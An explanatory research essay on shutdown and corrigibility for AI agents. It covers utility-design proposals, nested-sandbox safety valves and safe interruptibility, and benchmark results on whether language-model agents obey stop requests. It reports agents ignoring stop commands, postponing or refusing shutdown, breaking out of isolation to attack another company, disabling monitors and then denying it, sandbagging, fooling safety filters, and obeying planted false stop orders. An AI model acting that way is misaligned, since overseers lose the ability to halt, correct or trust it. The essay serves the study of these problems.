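Suppose somebody will press the paperclip agent's stop button at the end of the current step, and the bonus is 1.

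| Action | Value under the original goal | Payment under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips and refuse the stop | 100 | 100 |
| Make paperclips and accept the stop | 10 | 101 |
| Disable the button, with updates refused | 90 | 90 |
| Disable the button, with updates accepted | 90 | 91 |

The agent would refuse the stop under the original goal, or disable the button if it couldn't refuse, but with the new goal it makes paperclips and accepts the stop. The bonus doesn't depend on whether anyone sends an update, so the agent has no reason to provoke one.

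Hudson's main theorem has two parts. The first is that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent would choose the same actions if authorised updates never took effect. The second is that until somebody requests an update, the agent can earn as much under the original goal as an agent that had kept that goal. The first part holds because the payment depends only on what would happen if the agent refused an update. A refused update has no effect, so changing the effects of updates can't change any payment.

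The theorem applies only to goals that don't reward having a particular goal. The second part also requires that the agent's goal affect the world only through the agent's actions. In practice, preventing an update must leave the agent worse off by the measure of its current goal, because an agent that loses nothing by disabling the button has no reason not to disable it. Holtman's agents have the same weakness.

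Hudson also proves that the new agent acts optimally for a world in which authorised updates never change its original goal. Holtman's property S1 is much the same result for the balancing-term agent. Hudson's agent should therefore waste effort and neglect upkeep in the same way, for example by overhauling the presses just before a stop or letting a cooling pump rust.

The agent can also have a motive to interfere with the button if people would react to a refusal. Suppose they would respond to a refused stop by cutting the factory's power one step later. Making paperclips and refusing is then worth only 10 + 9 = 19, while secretly disabling the button is still worth 90. With the bonus, making paperclips and accepting is worth 20 and disabling the button is worth 91. So the agent disables the button to avoid people's reaction to a refusal that would never have happened. In Holtman's second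 car-factory simulation, the agent lobbied for the same reason. The goal still meets Hudson's definition of corrigible, but the agent fails the second requirement. Designers would have to calculate the bonus as if nobody reacted to a refusal.

### Two tests in small grids

Hudson tested the method on neural networks that controlled an agent on a grid. In the first experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each tile had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. One signal was authorised and the other wasn't, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. It could also refuse the authorised signal. The right behaviour was to disable the unauthorised signal, head for the goal and accept the authorised one.

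The table gives the results for 64 training runs of each kind, with both tiles active.

| Training | Accepted the authorised shutdown | Refused it | Pressed the button that disables it | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra 2 points for accepting | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Extra 128 points for accepting | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |
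| Hudson's method | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |

An acceptance rate of 89% is close to the maximum, because the signal came only 90% of the time. When neither tile was active, the agent trained with Hudson's method always reached the goal.

The agent with the 128-point reward rarely accepted shutdown, although accepting would have earned it four times as much as reaching the goal. All the agents had first practised on examples in which they refused, and this one evidently hadn't learned that accepting would earn it more. The experiment shows that agents can learn Hudson's goal quickly, but it provides little evidence of how a well-trained agent would respond to a large reward for shutting down.

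In the second experiment, the agent earned a point for each piece of fruit it picked. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit. Where 40% of the squares held fruit, agents trained with Hudson's method accepted an update in 98% of trials, compared with 88% for agents given a large reward for accepting and 5% for agents with the ordinary reward. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, picking about one piece every two trials, while agents with the ordinary reward picked eight per trial.

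The agents given a large reward did worst when they were next to ripe fruit. Hudson attributes this to the agents skipping the ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit that would trigger an update, which the third requirement forbids.

### Does Hudson's criticism of Holtman hold?

Hudson says Holtman's balancing term has a problem similar to one in Orseau and Armstrong's earlier design, which works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

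Holtman's model includes signals, so the point about them doesn't apply to it. The point about the agent is partly right, because Holtman's proofs for the input terminal put the compute core outside the world. Hudson's model includes the agent's goal in the state of the world, so actions can change that goal. But Holtman had also analysed an agent that could rewrite its own reward function, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*.

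Hudson's method adds a useful protection against tampering. The payment comes before the action takes effect, so the agent can't raise the payment by choosing an action that alters its goal or the system that calculates the payment. This holds even if training has mistakenly taught the agent to value the payment for its own sake. However, the method doesn't repair the original goal. If that goal rewards the paperclip sensor's reading, altering the sensor will have a high predicted total and earn a high payment.

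### No preference between long and short lives

Thornley's second theorem showed that a useful agent that can rank any two prospects or call them equal will usually care whether the button ends up pressed. In 2025 he proposed an agent that can't always compare prospects this way, because it has preferences only between lives of the same length.

Having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. An agent that considered three facts in a short life exactly as good as three in a long one would have to prefer four in the long one to three in the short one. Thornley's agent prefers four facts to three within a long life, but has no preference between any long life and any short one, including those in all 36 pairs from his earlier example. *The Veto Variable* notes that its argument that agents benefit from weaker human control doesn't cover an agent with gaps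 like these in its preferences.

This could, for example, prevent the paperclip agent from interfering with the button. Suppose the button might stop the agent at the end of the current step, and blocking the button would make a stop less likely but not impossible.

| | Value if the agent stops after this step | Value if it keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 |
| Spend the step blocking it | 0 | 90 |

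An ordinary agent blocks the button to make it more likely that it keeps running. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for the case where it is stopped and the case where it isn't. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained neural networks to behave this way on grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make its life longer. They call their training reward DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length" histories. It pays less for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, which encourages the agent to vary them. They measured two things:

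- *Neutrality* is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of a life of length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects in a life of each length with the most it could have expected to collect in that time, then averages the results according to how often each length occurs.

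The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. But when a run has two possible lengths, a neutral agent still presses the button that extends the run in about half of its runs. It avoids interfering only when interference would leave it worse off for each possible length.

Thorstad objects that an agent can get the maximum score for usefulness and still achieve far less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life and a hundred in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long life and collects a hundred. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum score because both do as well as possible in the time they have. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and who ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

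Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. With two equally likely lengths of life, the neutral agent in Thorstad's example always collects at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent, but the number it gives up can grow without limit. Routine safety could also suffer. Suppose a faulty boiler might destroy the agent, and repairing the boiler would mean making one fewer paperclip. For any given length of life, skipping the repair yields one more paperclip, so the agent skips it. The agent would need another reason to maintain the boiler, such as a penalty for endangering people.

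Hudson objects that an agent of this kind treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose someone has pressed the button, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. The agent can spend its last step making ten paperclips or preparing to double its output in case it keeps running. Making paperclips is worth 10 if it stops and 100 if it doesn't. Preparing is worth 0 if it stops and 0.9 × 200 = 180 if it doesn't. An agent that gives both outcomes equal weight compares averages of 55 and 90, so it prepares, even though people may have pressed the button to prevent those preparations.

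This design aims to meet the second and third requirements, and it does so to the extent that interfering would leave the agent worse off for each possible length of its life. It doesn't make the agent shut itself down, so the first requirement depends on a button that works. It also doesn't address other agents that the agent builds, and Thorstad's example shows how it can fall short on the fifth requirement.

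### An agent that wants to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2025) make shutdown the agent's main goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops this into a safeguard against an agent that turns out to be more capable than its makers expected. The agent also has a secondary goal of doing useful work, which it pursues as long as it can't reach its own off switch. Alternatively, people could promise to shut it down once it had done a job well.

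Conitzer imagines the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is weak enough for a dangerously capable agent to escape, and the outer one is as strong as people can make it. A simple, reliable off switch sits between the two. People would choose the ways out of the inner sandbox according to the abilities that worry them. For instance, if they feared the agent might gain unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a web page that shut the agent down as soon as it visited.

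In this design, the agent's own abilities trigger the stop, whereas the other designs in this section rely on people to notice a problem and order one. This would help if the agent had hidden what it could do, or if people were enjoying its benefits too much to switch it off.

The obvious danger is that the agent will provoke its own shutdown. If it can't reach the switch but can send messages, it might threaten people until they turn it off. Conitzer proposes that any ability to manipulate people should also give the agent an easier way to get itself shut down, such as persuading someone to visit the web page. But people may misjudge which abilities are dangerous or how hard each way of getting shut down is.

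The agent could also shut itself down in a harmful way. In Conitzer's examples, it might destroy everything around it, delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make success more certain, or first build other powerful systems to check that it has really stopped. Building those systems would violate the fourth requirement. The design easily meets the first two requirements, because the agent prefers the button to be pressed, but it deliberately gives up the third. It meets the fifth only while the agent can't reach the switch.

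People could defeat the safeguard by restarting the agent in a stronger inner sandbox each time it escaped, until it was capable enough to do harm before reaching the switch. Conitzer also warns that if the agent worked well for years, people might come to depend on it for their survival, and it might then find a way to turn itself off.

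## Stopping language-model agents

A language-model agent runs in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file editor or an email account. The model responds with a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model responds again. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the model by itself only produces text. Its command to send an email works only because the program has access to the account.

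This loop has no place for Holtman's input terminal. Developers may use rewards in training, but the trained model doesn't use a reward function as it works, so nobody can replace it mid-task. Any goals the model has come from its training and its instructions. Giving it new instructions resembles uploading a new reward function, but a language model has only a trained tendency to follow the latest instruction, while ITC has to use the function its terminal is sending because its design gives it no other way to score a plan. A designer also can't trace the arrows in a language model's planning to check that a future stop doesn't affect its choices.

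A stop request usually reaches the model as text, in the same input as the task, the files the agent has opened and any messages from strangers. The model has to work out which text to obey. When the conversation gets too long, the program running the agent may also drop some of the text, possibly including the stop request.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had an inbox connected to an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw. Yue had told the agent to ask for approval, but it lost this instruction when the conversation was condensed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored repeated remote commands to stop. Yue had to stop it from the computer it was running on. Holtman's terminal sends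 the reward function continuously, so his agent doesn't have to remember it. But the lost instruction explains only why Yue's agent didn't ask for approval, not why it ignored the new commands.

### A request and a halt

Yue's remote commands were requests, so they could work only if the model obeyed them, but ending the program halted the agent regardless.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared two ways of stopping an agent on six models, most of them older. While the agent was working on a task, a message telling it to stop appeared in the output of one of its tools. When the model chose whether to stop, the agent stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, and none of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of 20. In another 120 trials, the surrounding program looked for the message and ended the loop itself,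 and the agent stopped every time. That result follows from how the program works, so these trials checked only that the code ran properly with real models.

A model can also notice a request without obeying it. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, agents using GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini were checking a server's health when they received a request to halt. All 20 agents that received it as a message in the conversation mentioned it, while none of the 20 that received it in the output of a command did. None of the 40 stopped. They ran two or three more commands on average, and those that mentioned the request tended to do so only after finishing the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the same kind.

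### What interruptions teach a learning agent

Whether a model obeys a request depends on its training, and interruptions during training can teach an agent to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

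Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to make the interruption a forced change in the robot's own actions. In the robot's records, it then looks as if the robot had decided to go back indoors. Whether this is enough depends on the learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

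- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. If a person interrupts the agent in s′, Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so the interruption lowers its estimate of the action that led to s′. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, even if the interruption kept the agent from taking it.

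Suppose the paperclip agent can choose between two halls. In the first, it makes ten paperclips a step, but people force it to rest in half of the steps. In the second, it makes nine a step, and nobody can see it to interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.9, Sarsa estimates the first hall's value at 50 and the second's at 90, so the agent moves to the second. Q-learning estimates 100 and 90, so the agent stays in the first, where people can interrupt it. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, by calculating its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

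The proofs require the stop signal to sometimes have no effect at first, because an agent that people always interrupt at the same point may never learn what lies beyond it. The chance that the signal works then rises towards certainty. Ignoring some stop signals may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an emergency stop on a dangerous machine.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether other kinds of learning, including methods that search directly for a policy with a high total reward, could be made safe as easily. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that maximising total reward directly gives an agent reason to avoid interruptions. The agent can change its surroundings, for instance by hiding or disabling an off switch, or change its own behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the interruption, for instance by looking harmless to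 an overseer. Q-learning gives an agent no reason to do either. But an agent that ignores every change to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage to its motors, so it won't try to avoid that damage.

Developers commonly train language-model agents by reinforcing whole runs that scored well, which is closer to direct reward maximisation than to Q-learning. If an interrupted run scores badly because the task is unfinished, training may favour habits that prevent interruptions. Discarding the interrupted runs is not a safe fix, since *Safely Interruptible Agents* warns that this is also likely to bias what the agent learns. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models have learned to avoid being stopped.

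### Seven models asked to stop

The largest recent test is by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. Their method turns almost any record of an agent at work into a test of whether a model will stop:

1. Take a record of an agent working on a task.
2. Cut the record off at some point and insert a request to shut down.
3. Give the result to the model as its own conversation so far, and see what it does next.

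The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature. Its instructions identify the trusted operator's key, so it can use this check to tell a genuine request from a forgery. If it tries to continue the task, the test records its command without running it.

Biyani and colleagues used 50 records from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains real software faults to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They wrote six requests, ranging from a plain "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, and inserted each at ten points in every record. They planned 63,000 trials across seven models. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model postponed, refused or tried to keep working.

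| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Some of the remaining responses were empty or badly formed rather than stops, and the researchers counted these separately. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen gave a valid order to stop in only 74% of its responses and DeepSeek in 72%, while the other five models did so in about 94% or more. Conversely, about a fifth of the SWE-chat failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

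The effect of timing differed between the collections. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last, and more of the later failures came with a claim that the task was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. These figures are averages, and two models had opposite trends. Qwen's rate fell from 22% to 3%, mostly because it called the request suspicious less often. DeepSeek's rose from 1% to 12%, then dropped to 9%. On SWE-chat, timing made little difference overall. Position was measured in messages, so a request halfway through a record did not necessarily arrive when half the work was done.

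On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the request and found its signature valid. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When warned about its budget, Kimi treated an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

Models stopped less reliably when they could not check a request. Biyani and colleagues had earlier sent the same requests as ordinary text, with no trusted operator or signature. They also hid a false stop order in files and search results that the agent read during its task. The correct response to this order was to continue the task. The table shows the results of both tests on Terminal-Bench 2.

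| Model | Failed to comply with an unsigned request | Stopped for a hidden false order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Most of the models that obeyed nearly every unsigned request were also easy for an outsider to stop. Perez describes a case outside such tests in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

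Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the researchers had two other models estimate the probability that each conversation was an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests, close to the 0.81 for real conversations in a separate collection, and about 0.95 and 0.98 for tests from the other two collections. The low failure rates on SWE-chat are therefore more believable, although the tested models may respond to different clues.

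A more serious limitation is that the shutdown request always arrives in these tests. They address the first requirement from Soares and colleagues, that the agent shut down when told to, but not the second, that it have no incentive to prevent the order. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

### Survival, confusion or unfinished work

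In an earlier experiment, Schlatter and colleagues found that some 2025 models often resisted being shut down mid-task, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced this. The models may have had some motive to survive, or they may have been confused by instructions to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it.

Thorstad cites evidence that the models resisted because they were confused by their instructions. When researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still, the resistance disappeared in all three models they tried. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to explain if the models had been trying to survive. Thorstad adds that the original experiment covered a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that once the instructions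 were clear, the resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but he doesn't think the experiment is much evidence about whether an agent would resist when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

Biyani and colleagues have since tested far more tasks, which partly answers the complaint about relying on one. Their results also suggest a third explanation, that the agent had unfinished work. In each collection, between 26% and 34% of the failures included a statement that the task took priority or was nearly done. Doubt about whether the request was genuine was the stated reason for 39% of failures on Terminal-Bench, but only 8% on SWE-bench, where half of the failures came with no explanation. The researchers' list of reasons had no category for self-preservation,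 so any such statements would probably be among the 5% to 12% they labelled "other". The reasons a model writes may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

Like the paperclip agent, a model that prioritizes its task can be as hard to stop as one that prioritizes its own survival. Clearer instructions help if the model misinterprets which instruction takes priority, but they give less assurance if it correctly interprets the instruction to stop and still prioritizes finishing the task.

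### Stops that don't need the agent's cooperation

Even a 1% failure rate is high for an emergency stop. Perez argues that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one of the inputs that affect the model's output, so a stop must use controls that the agent can't alter, disable or get around. The program that runs the model is ordinary software, so people can revoke its passwords, close its accounts or cut its connections, whatever the model writes.

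The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, takes the same view. Its guidance on agents recommends that developers put the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also cites advice from Singapore's regulator that kill switches should run on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. In Holtman's design, by contrast, the stop signal goes through the compute core, and the agent's own planning stops the machines.

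An abrupt halt can leave work half done. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend several levels of intervention, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it and finally ending it. They would also make whoever controls its computing environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. Some companies propose grouping an agent's actions into batches that people can reverse together. This could restore an altered file but couldn't recall an email that somebody had already read.

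*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) called installing a kill switch "no technical challenge" and described training an agent not to avoid it as the difficult part. That description fits one program on one computer, like Yue's. But many agents now work across cloud services and other companies' systems, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where somebody had the chance to stop an agent but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means.

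An incident in July 2026 shows how an agent can escape its owner's controls. Perez recounts that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut it out, but did not know who was behind it. It took OpenAI another four days to work out that the attackers were its own agents. A switch on the program that runs an agent is of little use while nobody knows which program to switch off. Munirathinam also notes that his interceptor has no effect on an agent running outside the loop it monitors.

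### What the agent's incentives still affect

An external halt works only if somebody uses it, and the agent can influence that decision. Perez points to experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms overseeing them and then denied it, or deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. An agent that would lose by being stopped has a reason to hide its faults, look for a password that nobody has revoked, or start a copy of itself on another company's computers. Methods such as Hudson's transformed goal and Thornley's equal-length preferences try to remove that reason, so that external controls would face less resistance from the agent.

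The halt can also change what the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment in which developers put a learned filter around an agent to block dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter. An external stop is a similar wrapper, so if developers use it during training and reward only finished tasks, they may train the agent to get past the stop they intend to rely on later.

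Cooperation is also useful when a stop is planned. *Safely Interruptible Agents* considers a robot that people switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. People would want the robot to accept the interruption and arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. An agent that has learned to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again won't do this, and Orseau and Armstrong thought the problem might need a completely different solution.
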